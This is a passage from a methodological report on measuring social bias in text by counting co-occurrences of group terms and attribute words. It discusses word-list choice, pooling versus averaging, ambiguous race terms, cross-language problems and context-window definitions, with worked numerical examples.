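van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, tried to reproduce all of this. The original code was not public, so they rewrote it from the paper's description and a long email exchange with Antoniak. They confirmed the main claims. Results for the "female" lists again varied widely, shuffled pairs behaved differently from the intended ones, and overlapping lists had low coherence. They also checked the 18 papers and agreed with the table of sources.

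The reproduction differed from the original paper in two ways. First, its vocabularies were very different in size, and the cause was never found. The Wikipedia articles, for example, had 228,318 distinct words, against 546,828 in the original paper. The reproduction reports that its figure is much closer to the official statistics for that dataset. Second, the negative relationship between similarity and explained variation held for the Wikipedia and *New York Times* texts, but was almost absent or slightly positive for the Goodreads reviews. The relationship between similarity and coherence was negative in every collection. The reproduction therefore supports the general warning about lists more firmly than it supports any rule for predicting which lists will fail.

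### What carries over to direct counts

The results about word pairs do not apply to co-occurrence counts, because these counts do not pair the words in their lists. The correlation of −0.67 does not apply either, because it describes the geometry of embeddings.

The faults in the lists themselves do carry over to co-occurrence counts. Suppose that each of the 19 surnames on both lists appears near "lawyer" 100 times, while "Howard", which is only on the Black list, appears near it 150 times and "Nelson", which is only on the white list, 50 times. The Black list then has 2,050 hits and the white list 1,950, or 51% and 49% of the total. The counts for "Howard" and "Nelson" differ threefold, but the shared names hide the difference almost completely.

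If "america" appears twice in a list, a program that goes through the list word by word will count it twice, while one that first removes duplicates will count it once. A name that never occurs in the corpus contributes nothing, so a list of 30 names may effectively contain only four. Van der Togt and colleagues had to leave some lists out of their comparisons for this reason.

Antoniak and Mimno did not measure how much a direct count changes when an analyst swaps one reasonable word list for another, but word frequencies give a good idea of the answer.

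### A few pronouns dominate a pooled count

Most direct counts pool the list, which means that they treat a hit for any word on it as a hit for the group. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, pooled eight female and eight male words that are common in this field, and they published how often each one occurs in the English Wikipedia of April 2021:

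| Female term | Occurrences | Share of list | Male term | Occurrences | Share of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 3,720,408 | 44.4% | he | 11,815,189 | 47.6% |
| she | 3,517,570 | 42.0% | his | 9,603,118 | 38.7% |
| daughter | 294,043 | 3.5% | him | 1,811,552 | 7.3% |
| female | 282,159 | 3.4% | son | 541,828 | 2.2% |
| woman | 236,954 | 2.8% | man | 443,881 | 1.8% |
| sister | 179,511 | 2.1% | brother | 287,544 | 1.2% |
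| girl | 141,616 | 1.7% | male | 181,471 | 0.7% |
| hers | 5,706 | 0.1% | boy | 124,326 | 0.5% |

"He" and "his" make up 86% of all occurrences of terms on the male list, and "she" and "her" make up 86% for the female list. These figures count every occurrence of the terms, not just those near a given word. But if an occupation appears at about the same rate near every term on a list, the same two words will also account for about 86% of its co-occurrences with that list.

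Adding a noun to such a list therefore changes little. A ninth female noun as frequent as "daughter" would account for 3.4% of all occurrences of the terms in the longer list. Even if "lawyer" were three times as common near the new noun as near the other terms, the rate of "lawyer" near female terms would rise by only about 7%.

Removing the pronouns would eliminate 94% of the male list's occurrences and 86% of the female list's. Male terms are three times as frequent as female terms on the full lists, but only 1.4 times as frequent when just the nouns remain. A word that is equally common near every term would therefore have a male share of 75% with the full lists and 58% with the nouns. The conditional ratio corrects for this shift, but not for the change of subject matter. More than half of the remaining male occurrences are "son" or "brother", so the count would come largely from passages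 about families, where words such as "heir" are common and "engineer" probably is not.

The same reasoning suggests what would happen if the six lists from the Goodreads experiment were used for direct counts:

| First words on the list | Pronouns on the list |
|---|---|
| woman, women, she, her | she, her (twice), hers |
| sister, female, woman, girl | she, her, hers |
| woman, girl, she, mother | she, her, herself |
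| woman, girl, mother, daughter | she |
| lady, saleswoman, noblewoman, hostess | none |
| baker, counselor, nanny, librarians | none |

The lists in the top three rows should give nearly the same pooled counts, however much their nouns differ, as long as the program ignores the repeated "her". The fourth lacks the most frequent female word in Wikipedia. The fifth matches women only where the text gives them a title or a gendered job. The last lists stereotypically female occupations and contains no words for women.

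### Pooling or averaging

The alternative to pooling is averaging over the words, as Rekabsaz and colleagues do. Valentini and colleagues pool the list in their PMI measure but average over it in their embedding measure. The word "hers" therefore supplies less than a thousandth of the female evidence in the PMI measure and an eighth in the embedding measure. When the two measures disagree about a word, some of the disagreement may come from the different word weights and not from the difference between counts and embeddings.

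Suppose an attribute word occurs 10 times per million context words near "she", "her" and "hers", and 50 times per million near each of the five female nouns. The pooled rate, using the Wikipedia frequencies, is about 15 per million, close to the rate for pronouns, while the unweighted average over the eight words is 35 per million.

Averaging keeps the pronouns from dominating the score, but it makes the score depend on words with very little data. At 20 context words per occurrence, the 5,706 occurrences of "hers" provide about 114,000 context words. An attribute word that makes up one in a million words would be expected to appear among them about 0.1 times. A single chance occurrence would make its rate near "hers" almost nine times the expected rate, and a count of zero would again require smoothing.

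Pooling measures the text around all mentions of women, most of which are pronouns. Averaging comes closer to measuring the idea of womanhood that the listed words share. An analyst who is unsure which to use can report separate pooled scores for the pronouns and the nouns. If the two scores agree, the choice of words on the list has little effect on the result.

### The double role of "her"

English uses "her" where it has both "him" and "his" for men: "I saw him" and "I saw his car" become "I saw her" and "I saw her car". Lists that pair "she" and "her" with "he" and "his" therefore count references to women as grammatical objects but miss those to men. In the Wikipedia corpus, leaving out "him" loses 1.8 million occurrences, or 7% of the male total. One of the most widely reused pairs of lists, from a 2016 paper on embeddings, omits "him". The lists in the six-sentence example at the start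 of this report do too, although none of its sentences contains the word.

One of the lists above repeats "her" on the female side. This balances the two sides when the analyst averages over words, but in a pooled count it may cause every "her" to be counted twice.

The double role of "her" also makes it hard to remove possessives from the female list. Possessives often indicate the wrong person's gender, as in "the doctor and his nurse", and "his" makes up 39% of the male list. An analyst can remove "his" and keep "him", but removing "her" would also remove its uses as a grammatical object. If "her" divides in the same way as "his" and "him" do, about 84% of its occurrences are possessive. Separating the two uses requires a program that labels each word's grammatical role, and such programs make mistakes.

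### Names

Pronouns work for gender, but no English pronoun indicates race or nationality. Researchers who study these groups use either labels, such as "Hispanic", or names. With names, they can also find people whose race the text never mentions.

It is hard to find names that are both common within a group and distinctive of it. The Implicit Association Test lists for Black Americans contain names such as "Lakisha" and "Tyrone", which few other Americans have, but most Black Americans don't have them either. The census surnames are common among Black Americans, but the 19 shared names show that they are common among white Americans too. A list of distinctive names therefore measures associations with a small part of the group, and perhaps with a particular generation or social class. Antoniak and Mimno cite a 2019 study that compared names with pronouns in embeddings and found that some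 classes of words captured age instead of gender.

Many names also have other meanings. The published lists include "Hong" as a Chinese surname, so a single-word search will count every mention of Hong Kong as a mention of Chinese people. One list of Black first names includes "Kenya", and the accompanying list of white names includes "Chip", "Amber", "Crystal" and "Frank". Antoniak and Mimno converted all their text to lower case because the lists differ in capitalization. After this, a program cannot tell a man named Chip from a computer chip, and a direct count would associate white people with electronics.

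### "Black" and "white"

The most serious cases of ambiguity are "white" and "black", the two most common labels for race. *Towards Fairer Health Recommendations* (2024) contrasts a medical passage that gives survival rates for "white women" and "black women" with one that describes the white matter of the spinal cord. A list that contains "white" matches both. The paper addresses classifiers that detect biased sentences, which may learn to recognise racial terms instead of bias. It proposes word sense disambiguation, in which a program uses the surrounding words to decide which meaning applies.

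Colour words can inflate the count for either group, depending on the corpus. "White blood cells" and "white matter" add false hits for white people in medical writing, while "black market" and "black coffee" add false hits for Black people in other texts. The two disease studies reached opposite results, which shows how much the choice of terms can matter.

Hansen and colleagues searched RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model with about 1.2 trillion tokens, for mentions of 18 diseases. Of the race terms near those mentions, 45.7% were terms for Black people and 37.7% were terms for white people. Black people make up 12.1% of the US population and white people 57.8%. Hansen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. "Black" may often refer to a colour, writers may leave out the race of white patients, and American discussions of race may concentrate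 on Black and white people and leave out others. The first explanation is incomplete because "white" can also refer to a colour. Colour uses would account for the surplus of Black terms only if they inflated the count for "black" more than the count for "white".

Chen and colleagues, a team that includes several people from the earlier study, studied the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text for training language models. With revised keywords, white people were the most frequent racial group for 87 of 89 diseases. The team published counts for 15 diseases with official US statistics. These total about 590,000 hits for white people and 354,000 for Black people, or 0.6 Black hits for each white one, compared with 1.2 in the earlier study.

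It is tempting to credit the better keywords, but several things changed at once:

| | Hansen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | RedPajama | the Pile |
| Source of group terms | PubMed headings and clinicians | HolisticBias, revised by physicians and an anthropologist |
| Racial groups | 6 | 6 |
| Gender groups | 2 | 3 |
| Diseases | 18 | 89 |
| Most frequent racial group | Black (45.7% of race hits) | white (87 of 89 diseases) |

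They also used a wider window. The Pile, unlike RedPajama, includes a large body of biomedical papers from PubMed Central. Research papers often report the race of all participants, including white ones, and often mention white blood cells. Either practice would raise the white count even if the keywords stayed the same.

Both papers leave their group terms to a code repository instead of printing them, a practice Antoniak and Mimno criticise, so a reader of the papers cannot see which words the revision added or removed. To isolate the cause, someone would have to run both lists on both corpora. Chen and colleagues have already released counts with the revised keywords for four parts of RedPajama (arXiv, GitHub, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange), though they did not analyse them. Comparing these with the earlier counts for the same parts would hold the text constant and show much of the effect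 of the keywords.

Chen and colleagues knew that "white" can also refer to blood cells. To separate the racial uses of such words from the others, they tried named entity recognition, in which a program marks the terms in a text that belong to set categories, but dropped it because it was too slow for a corpus of this size. Their counts allow a rough estimate of how common the other uses would have to be to close the gap between the groups. For mental illness, they found 80,879 white hits and 64,684 Black hits. If all the Black hits referred to people, the two groups would be level if 20% of the white hits referred to something else. For diabetes, it would take 43%. Nobody has measured the true percentage, but reading a few hundred randomly chosen hits for each disease would give a usable estimate with little work.

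Analysts who cannot run a disambiguation program can accept "white" only before a word for people, such as "women" or "patients". This removes most false hits but also some true ones, as in "patients who were white". They can instead exclude known phrases such as "white blood" and "white matter", which keeps more true hits but requires someone to think of all the phrases. They can also drop the ambiguous words.

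Stranisci and colleagues used this last approach in June 2026. They audited the filters that developers use to remove harmful text from training data, to see whether the filters remove mentions of some groups more often than others. From 102,727 English web documents, they extracted sentences that mention gender or regional origin, then dropped ambiguous and low-frequency mentions. This left 70,925 sentences for gender, 47,031 for the distinction between transgender and cisgender people (those who are not transgender), and 9,975 for 17 world regions. The paper does not list the dropped terms or how many sentences each had contributed.

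Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a filter based on a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3% of those that mentioned Central America and 46.4% of those that mentioned Western Europe. Stranisci and colleagues interpret such gaps as the erasure of marginalised groups. So high a rate could also arise if most of the Central American sentences came from one kind of page, such as adult advertising, or from one nationality word with a second use. Dropping ambiguous words helps only to the extent that researchers identify them correctly, and readers can check those choices only if the paper prints the words.

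### People whom the lists miss

Most gender lists contain only male and female terms. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that their 16 words imply a binary understanding of gender. Hansen and colleagues left out non-binary people because they lacked disease statistics for this group and because the GPT-4 study they compared their results with had also left it out. Chen and colleagues included a non-binary category, which was the least frequent of their three gender categories.

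A low count for non-binary people is hard to interpret. Many non-binary people use "they", which an analyst cannot put on the list because it would also match every plural use. The count therefore includes non-binary people only where the text labels them explicitly, while it includes men and women through millions of pronouns. Explicit labels are also most likely to occur in passages about gender, so the words that occur near them may be associated with that topic rather than with non-binary people.

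Groups that appear in few sentences cause a related problem, even when the words for them are clear. Seven of the 17 regions in the audit had fewer than 50 sentences, and Stranisci and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis.

Word lists can also undercount majorities, because writers tend not to mention what they take for granted. Hansen and colleagues call this the "white default". If 100 case reports describe 80 white patients and 20 Black patients, and the writers state the race of every Black patient but of only one white patient in five, the text contains 16 white labels and 20 Black ones. The Black share of the labels is then 56%, although Black patients make up 20% of the cases. A better list of labels cannot correct this, because the reports do not label the other 64 white patients.

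Names can recover some of them, but with the problems described above. A simpler precaution is to report how often the attribute appears with no group term nearby. In the RedPajama study, 43.3% of disease mentions had a gender term within 50 words on either side, but only 8.2% had a race term. The finding that Black people are over-represented is therefore based on about one disease mention in twelve, and the rest may well concern patients of any race.

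## Choosing the occupations, traits and other attributes

A direct count needs a list of group terms, but a list of attribute terms is optional. An analyst can use a fixed list of occupations, traits or diseases chosen in advance, or run an open search, in which the program scores every word in the corpus and reports the ones most skewed towards each group.

### Fixed lists and open searches

Bommasani and Liang use a fixed list of 104 professions tracked by the US census, taken from an earlier study of embeddings. A list like this makes results comparable across the studies that use it, and the scores can be compared with official figures. It also stops the analyst from picking words that suit the argument after seeing the counts.

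A fixed list covers only the words on it. Labour statistics cover paid jobs, so a list drawn from them would probably leave out "homemaker", which had the highest female share of the 220 occupations that Thaler and colleagues counted. An occupation list also cannot show how a text describes people's looks, temper or family life.

An open search can find associations with words that were not listed in advance. In the six-sentence example, it would score 13 words instead of two. "Said", "was", "tired", "shift" and "over" appear only with female terms, and "called", "thanked" and "wife" only with male terms. Few analysts would have listed "tired", and in a larger corpus that pattern could be the most interesting finding. "Was" appears only with female terms by chance. "Wife" appears only with male terms because the text mentions a man's wife, so the program would report a word for women as strongly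 male.

An open search therefore needs its own list of words to exclude because they are gendered by definition. "Wife", "king" and "actress" clearly belong on it, but "pregnant", "beard", "ballerina" and "Mary" are harder to decide. Someone studying stereotypes would probably exclude "pregnant", while someone studying how medical texts discuss patients might keep it. The average score that Qian and colleagues report for all gender-neutral words depends partly on which words they treated as neutral.

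Open searches also score one word at a time. If a corpus contains fifty different insults aimed at women, each used three times, no single word will stand out. A fixed list that pools the fifty insults would detect the pattern.

Valentini and colleagues found that the PMI-based score leans slightly male for words of every frequency, so a small majority of male-leaning words in an open search is weak evidence of bias. Comparing each word's score with the average for the same corpus is safer than comparing it with zero. Arithmetic alone can produce such a lean, because the shares of all words near female terms add up to 100%, as do the shares near male terms. Suppose a few strongly female words make up 6% of the words near female terms and 2% of those near male terms. The remaining words then make up 94% and 98%, so they must lean male on average. It is unclear whether this explains the lean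 in Wikipedia.

The choice of formula also matters more in an open search, because it determines whether rare or common words fill the top of the ranking. Instead of normalising the PMI, an analyst could sort words into frequency bands and rank them only within each band. Aka and colleagues reject this as a manual and discontinuous form of normalisation, but the score within each band remains an ordinary ratio, which readers can interpret.

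### Words that already name a gender

Fixed lists can contain gendered words as well. Bommasani and Liang tested their measure on eight occupations in English Wikipedia, and two of these, "businessman" and "businesswoman", name a gender outright. On their scale, −0.5 means that every counted context is male and 0.5 that every one is female. The automatic count gave these scores:

| Occupation | Score |
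|---|---|
| carpenter | −0.368 |
| soldier | −0.358 |
| businessman | −0.341 |
| librarian | −0.275 |
| pilot | −0.265 |
| dancer | 0.039 |
| nurse | 0.097 |
| businesswoman | 0.453 |

They included "businessman" and "businesswoman" as a check, since a measure that failed to separate them would be broken. But such words inflate a summary score. The average absolute score of the six other occupations is 0.23, and adding the pair raises it to 0.27, although the text is no more stereotyped.

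An analyst cannot find these words by looking for extreme scores either. "Businessman" scores as less male than "carpenter" and "soldier", even though human readers gave it the lowest possible score. Someone has to remove such words by hand.

### Averages that cancel

If the analyst keeps the signs when averaging, the gendered pair has the opposite effect. Its two scores largely offset each other, so the average moves towards zero, from −0.19 for the other six occupations to −0.13 for all eight.

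Opposite associations can cancel in any list, as they can in langfair's average. Here are invented scores, on the same scale, for four occupations in three texts:

| | Nurse | Librarian | Engineer | Pilot | Average | Average absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Text B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text C | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

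Text A is full of stereotypes and Text B has none, but their average scores are identical. Their average absolute scores differ, but Text A has the same average absolute score as Text C, which associates every occupation with men. Reporting both averages distinguishes all three texts. HELM's score averages distances, which are never negative, so it behaves like the average absolute score.

Traits can also be flattering or insulting. If "gentle" and "hysterical" both lean female, their scores do not cancel out, but their average shows only that the text links these traits with women, not whether it praises or insults them. Scoring favourable and unfavourable traits as separate lists avoids this problem.

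### Near-synonyms can disagree

Analysts often use a single word to represent a whole idea, and the result may depend on which word they pick. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* compares "nurture" and "nourish" in Wikipedia and finds a statistically significant gender bias for "nurture" but not for the less frequent "nourish". An analyst who had listed only "nourish" could not have known whether the text was neutral or there were too few data to detect a bias.

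Suppose, for example, that male and female terms are equally frequent, and two words both appear twice as often near female terms as near male ones. The first has 200 female hits and 100 male hits, a split that would almost never occur by chance. The second has 10 and 5, and 15 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. The association is equally strong for both words, but only the first has enough hits to detect it.

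The paper recommends listing all the relevant synonyms and forms of a word, for instance "nurtures" and "nurturing" as well as "nurture". This gives the count more data, but the most frequent word still dominates a pooled list of attributes, just as "he" dominates a pooled list of male terms. Near-synonyms may also appear in different kinds of passage. If an encyclopaedia uses "nurture" for parents raising children and "nourish" for rivers feeding farmland, the two words should have different scores, and the pooled score describes neither. Reporting each word's score alongside the pooled score would show the difference.

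### One word, several jobs

"Librarian" raises the reverse problem, since one word covers very different jobs. Bommasani and Liang picked it as a female-stereotyped occupation because most American librarians are women, but it leans male in Wikipedia. They explain that most librarians in Wikipedia held high-ranking posts, such as Librarian of Congress or head of a university library, and that men historically filled most of these. The word leans female in the word2vec embeddings they also tested.

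Their explanation is plausible, though they do not report counting the high-ranking librarians. An analyst could test it by scoring phrases such as "Librarian of Congress" separately and checking whether the remaining mentions still lean male. If they do, the explanation would be incomplete.

"Secretary" is probably worse. It can mean an office worker or a member of the US cabinet, and in news articles the cabinet meaning may well be more common. The count would then be weak evidence about office workers, even though most lists of stereotyped occupations include the word because of them.

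### Labels fixed before the count

Many studies do not score occupations individually. They sort them into "male" and "female" jobs in advance and count each set as a whole. Bommasani and Liang chose their stereotyped occupations from the labour figures in the 2000 US census. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, took their labels from WinoBias, a set of test sentences that pair stereotyped occupations with pronouns. They applied them to the One Billion Word Benchmark, the corpus behind ELMo, an early language model whose embeddings change with the sentence. They counted "he", "his" and "him" for men and "she" and "her" for women:

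| | Occurrences in the corpus | Co-occurrences with "male" occupations | Co-occurrences with "female" occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male pronouns | 5,300,000 | 170,000 | 81,000 |
| Female pronouns | 1,600,000 | 33,000 | 36,000 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that male pronouns occur more often than female pronouns with both stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations. Male pronouns account for 69% of the co-occurrences for the stereotypically female occupations, so by group share the corpus associates both kinds with men.

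The conditional ratio, which divides each count by the number of pronouns of the same gender, gives a different result. Female occupations come up 22.5 times per 1,000 female pronouns and 15.3 times per 1,000 male pronouns, so they lean female by a ratio of about 1.5. Male occupations come up 32.1 times per 1,000 male pronouns and 20.6 times per 1,000 female pronouns, so they lean male by about 1.6. By this measure, the corpus follows the stereotypes closely. An analyst who reported only one of the two scores would miss either the surplus of men or the division of jobs between the sexes.

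Because the table adds together the hits for all occupations with the same gender label, it cannot show an occupation whose lean contradicts its label, such as "librarian" in Wikipedia. A few frequent words can also account for most of a column's total. "Secretary" is one of the WinoBias occupations, and if the corpus often uses it for cabinet members, some of the 81,000 co-occurrences between male pronouns and female jobs may concern politicians. Publishing each occupation's score next to the totals would make both problems visible.

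Labels drawn from labour statistics are also tied to one place and time, like the statistics themselves.

### Languages in which the occupation has a gender

English has few gendered occupation words like "businesswoman", so an analyst can drop them. Such words are normal in Spanish and German. In Spanish, a male writer is "escritor" and a female writer is "escritora", although "periodista" (journalist) applies to both men and women. In German, a male teacher is "Lehrer" and a female teacher is "Lehrerin".

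This breaks the method in several ways. If the analyst lists only "escritor", the dictionary form, the count misses most mentions of individual women and the occupation looks male. If the analyst lists both forms and scores them separately, the scores mostly reflect grammar. Averaging the two scores can then hide a large imbalance. Suppose "escritora" has 90 co-occurrences with female terms and 10 with male terms, and "escritor" has 100 with female terms and 800 with male terms. Their female shares are 90% and 11%, which average to 51%, so the occupation looks balanced. Adding the counts together first gives 190 female co-occurrences out of 1,000, or 19%.

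Adding first is the better rule, but it does not remove every distortion. The masculine plural "escritores" can refer to a mixed group, so some hits for the masculine form do not refer specifically to men.

Translating the group terms also causes problems. German pronouns agree with the grammatical gender of the noun, so "sie" can refer to a lamp ("die Lampe") or to a person of either sex ("die Person"). It can also mean "they" or, with a capital letter, "you". In French, the possessive agrees with the thing owned, so "sa voiture" can mean "his car" or "her car". A program that used direct translations of the English lists would therefore count many hits that carry no information about anyone's gender.

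Chen, Mahoney and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages*, tried to measure gender bias in the Wikipedias of nine languages: Chinese, Spanish, English, Arabic, German, French, Farsi, Urdu and Wolof. They used word embeddings, so their scores are not direct counts, but they had to solve the same problems in choosing words. They started from a well-known English method with ten pairs of gender words and 327 occupations, including "saint" and "drug addict".

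They dropped six of the ten pairs, including "she" and "he" and "her" and "his", because these do not translate cleanly. They added "queen" and "king", "wife" and "husband", and "madam" and "sir". They also cut the occupations to 32, mainly to reduce the work of translating and checking them, and left out "bartender" because the job is not legal everywhere. They extended the calculation to handle occupations with separate feminine, masculine and neuter words.

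They compared the old and new lists on the English Wikipedia and found no statistically significant difference in the scores. They call this an encouraging validation of the new lists, but it is fairly weak evidence. A test with only 32 occupations can easily miss a real difference, and a check in English cannot show that the lists work in Urdu.

Losing the pronouns would remove most of the hits from a direct count. Translation also merges some of the remaining words, since French uses "fille" for both "girl" and "daughter".

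Spelling adds another difficulty, because a direct count finds only the spellings on the list. Urdu has its own words for "manager", but Urdu speakers often use the English word, which may be written in Latin letters or Urdu script. Wolof is mainly a spoken language, and its spelling varies with the writer's choice of English, French or Arabic conventions. A language may also have very little text to count. When Chen, Mahoney and colleagues compared the Wikipedias, the English one had 6,167,101 articles and the Wolof one had 1,422.

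## How much text counts as near: windows, sentences and documents

After settling both word lists, the analyst must decide how far apart two words can be and still count as a hit. The six-sentence example used the sentence as its context unit. A window of a few words or a whole document would have been equally legitimate but would have given different totals.

### Three kinds of co-occurrence

Evert (2011), in *Statistical Association and Multiword Expressions*, distinguishes three kinds of co-occurrence. In surface co-occurrence, two words appear within a fixed distance of each other. In textual co-occurrence, they appear in the same sentence or another segment of text. In syntactic co-occurrence, they are grammatically related, like an adjective and the noun it modifies.

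Evert illustrates the first two with a passage by Charles Dickens in which the wind carries off Mr Pickwick's hat. The surface count uses a span of four words on either side of "hat" that stops at the end of the sentence, and it finds "roll" twice. It misses a third instance because Dickens writes "it" there instead of "hat". Bias counts often have the same problem, because pronouns supply most of the matches for gender lists, and a writer who mentions a nurse in one sentence often doesn't write "she" until the next.

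The context unit also changes which items are counted in the two-by-two table. A surface count treats every word as an item, so the Dickens passage has 108 items, 20 of them near "hat". "Over" occurs three times in the passage, so 20 × 3 / 108 = 0.56 occurrences would be expected near "hat" by chance. There are two (the hat "rolled over and over"), which is 3.6 times the expected number. A sentence count has only five items, three of which contain "hat". "Over" appears in two of the five, so 3 × 2 / 5 = 1.2 shared sentences would be expected by chance, and there is one. "Hat" and "over" are therefore strongly associated in the surface count but slightly less associated than chance in the sentence count.

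Syntactic co-occurrence is the most precise option for some purposes. Levy and Goldberg illustrate this in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* with the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". A window of two words on each side of "discovers" includes "Australian", which describes the scientist rather than the discovery, and misses "telescope". A program that parses the grammar leaves out "Australian" and includes "telescope".

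For gender, though, grammar often connects the wrong words. The only direct grammatical link between a pronoun and an occupation in the six-sentence example is in "his nurse", where "his" refers to the doctor. Syntactic counts work better for labels such as "white", because they can include the word when it modifies "patients" and exclude it when it modifies "matter". Parser mistakes also cause errors in the counts. Evert cites one parser that correctly identified 89.3% of direct objects in English example sentences, and notes that languages with freer word order, such as German, are harder to parse.

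### From grammatical partners to shared topics

Narrow units tend to find words that belong to the same phrase, while wide ones find words that belong to the same subject. Evert shows the shift with the words most strongly associated with "sell" in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English:

| Context unit | Five strongest associations with "sell" |
|---|---|
| Noun that is the object of "sell" | goods, share, product, house, property |
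| Two words to the right | share, goods, product, house, ticket |
| Five words on each side | goods, product, share, copy, shop |
| Sentence | price, company, market, share, goods |

The first two rows list things that people sell. Sentences about selling often mention prices, which are not themselves sold. "Soul" is among the 21 strongest associations in the first two rows but not in the other two, because "sell your soul" is a fixed phrase and the rest of the sentence is rarely about souls.

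Research on embeddings has found the same tendency. Levy and Goldberg trained embeddings on English Wikipedia using windows of five words on each side, windows of two, and grammatical links instead of windows. With the widest windows, the nearest neighbours of "Florida" included places in the state, such as Gainesville, Jacksonville and Tampa. With grammatical links, they were other states, such as Texas and Louisiana. *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings* (2016) reports that the largest windows did best on a test of topical similarity and grammatical contexts on tests of functional similarity. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) treats sentences, paragraphs and documents as equivalent to very large windows, which capture topic. Embeddings measure indirect association, so these results cannot be used to predict how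 much a direct count will change, but Evert's lists are direct counts and change in the same direction.

Counting gendered words in a narrow window around "nurse" mostly measures how writers refer to nurses, as in "female nurse", "the nurse said she" and "his nurse", while a wide window measures who else is in the passage. For example, a hospital drama in which a male surgeon talks to female nurses will have many male words within 50 words of "nurse" but few within five.

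Widening the unit also adds background, meaning gendered words that have no connection with the attribute word. Suppose 30% of the gendered words in a corpus are female, and 45 female and 15 male terms appear within five words of "nurse", a female share of 75%. Widening the window to 50 words on each side adds 300 unrelated gendered words that follow the corpus's overall split, 90 female and 210 male. The totals become 135 and 225, so the female share drops to 37.5% and the conditional ratio falls from 7 to 1.4. "Nurse" now leans male by group share but still leans female by conditional ratio, though much less strongly. As the window keeps widening, the share approaches 30% and the ratio approaches 1 for every word in the corpus.

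### Recounting the sample text

The two short documents from the start show how much the context unit can matter in a small text. With windows, every gendered word in the window around an occurrence of the occupation adds a hit, and windows can cross sentence boundaries but not document boundaries. With sentences and documents, each unit adds at most one hit per group.

| Context unit | "Doctor", female to male | "Nurse", female to male |
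|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Two words on each side | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Two words on each side, stopping at the end of the sentence | 0 to 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Two words on each side, after removing "the", "and" and "was" | 3 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Three words on each side | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Document | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |

"Doctor" leans male in four rows and is balanced in two. "Nurse" is balanced in four rows and leans male in two. It never leans female, even though the only nurse whose gender is clear from the text is a woman.

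The sentence and the two-word window both give "doctor" a score of 1 to 2, but the female hit is different in each. In the sentence count, it is "she" in "She met the doctor", where "she" is somebody else. In the two-word window, it is "her" in "The doctor smiled. Her shift was over", where "her" might be the doctor or the woman who met the doctor. An analyst can discover this difference only by reading the hits.

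The third row depends on whether a window may cross a full stop. *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (2017) notes that researchers often train embeddings one sentence at a time, which makes every window stop at the sentence boundary even if they didn't intend that. Counting by sentence also depends on how a program finds the boundaries. A program that splits at every full stop will cut "Dr. Jones said she was late" after "Dr." and miss the co-occurrence of "Dr" and "she" if "Dr" is on the occupation list.

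Deleting common words changes the counts even more. Removing three short words that carry no gender changes the counts for "doctor" from 1 and 2 to 3 and 3, because the remaining words move closer together and more pronouns fall within the window. Analysts often delete such words ("stop words") as routine cleaning. If they do this before applying the window, a window of two covers more of the original text than its size suggests. Levy and Goldberg point out that word2vec does something similar when it discards some frequent words before forming its windows, which makes the results more topical.

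The document row gives 2 to 2 for both occupations because each document mentions both men and women, as most real documents do unless they are very short. Almost any novel contains "he", "she" and "doctor", so a count by document would find no gender bias in a collection of novels, however they portrayed doctors. HELM's score also uses whole documents, counting gendered words anywhere in a model's output. Its results may therefore depend on answer length, because longer answers will include more gendered words unrelated to the target word.

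### What "a window of ten" means

Papers also use "window" in two incompatible ways. Some give the number of words on each side of a term, and others give the total.

| Source | Stated window | Words on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and Goldberg | 5 | at most 5, on average 3 |
| Bordia and Bowman | 10 | 10 |
| Wambsganss and colleagues | 20 | 10 |
| Hansen and colleagues | 100 | 50 |

The second and third rows describe the same window. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) studied whether AI writing suggestions made German students' peer reviews more gendered. They adopted Bordia and Bowman's measure but defined window size as the total width, so they correctly report Bordia and Bowman's preferred size as 20, not 10. Someone who takes the number 10 from one paper and the definition from the other will use a window half as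 wide as intended.

The first row reflects the fact that word2vec treats the stated window size as a maximum and, for each word, draws the actual size at random between one and that maximum. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) notes that gensim, a widely used Python version of word2vec, does the same. A stated window of ten therefore averages 5.5 words, so a researcher who compares embeddings with direct counts "at the same window size" is usually comparing different windows.

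The unit of length can be ambiguous too. Hansen and colleagues measure their "token windows" in words separated by spaces. Chen and colleagues give windows of 50, 100 and 250 tokens without defining a token or stating whether the number covers both sides of the term. Their method builds on the earlier study, so 250 probably means 125 words on each side. But "token" can also mean the pieces that language models split text into, and long disease names often split into several.

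### Giving nearer words more weight

A fixed ten-word window counts a word ten places away as much as the next word and ignores a word eleven places away. Distance weighting instead makes words count less the farther away they are. Word2vec's random window sizes have this effect, because nearby words fall inside more of the windows. For a maximum window of three words, *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* lists a weight of 2/3 in word2vec and 1/2 in GloVe for a word two places away. In the sample text, applying word2vec's weights (1, 2/3 and 1/3) to the three-word window changes the female-to-male ratio for "doctor" from 2:3 to 1:1.67, which raises the male share from 60% to 62.5%.

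Bordia and Bowman tested a much longer version on whole corpora. Their fixed window, which they chose after trying sizes from 5 to 15, gives each of the ten words on either side a weight of 5%. Their "infinite" window has no limit, but the weight starts at 5% for the adjacent word and is multiplied by 0.95 for every further word. The nearest ten words on a side carry 40% of that side's weight and the nearest 45 carry 90%, so in practice the window is a few sentences long.

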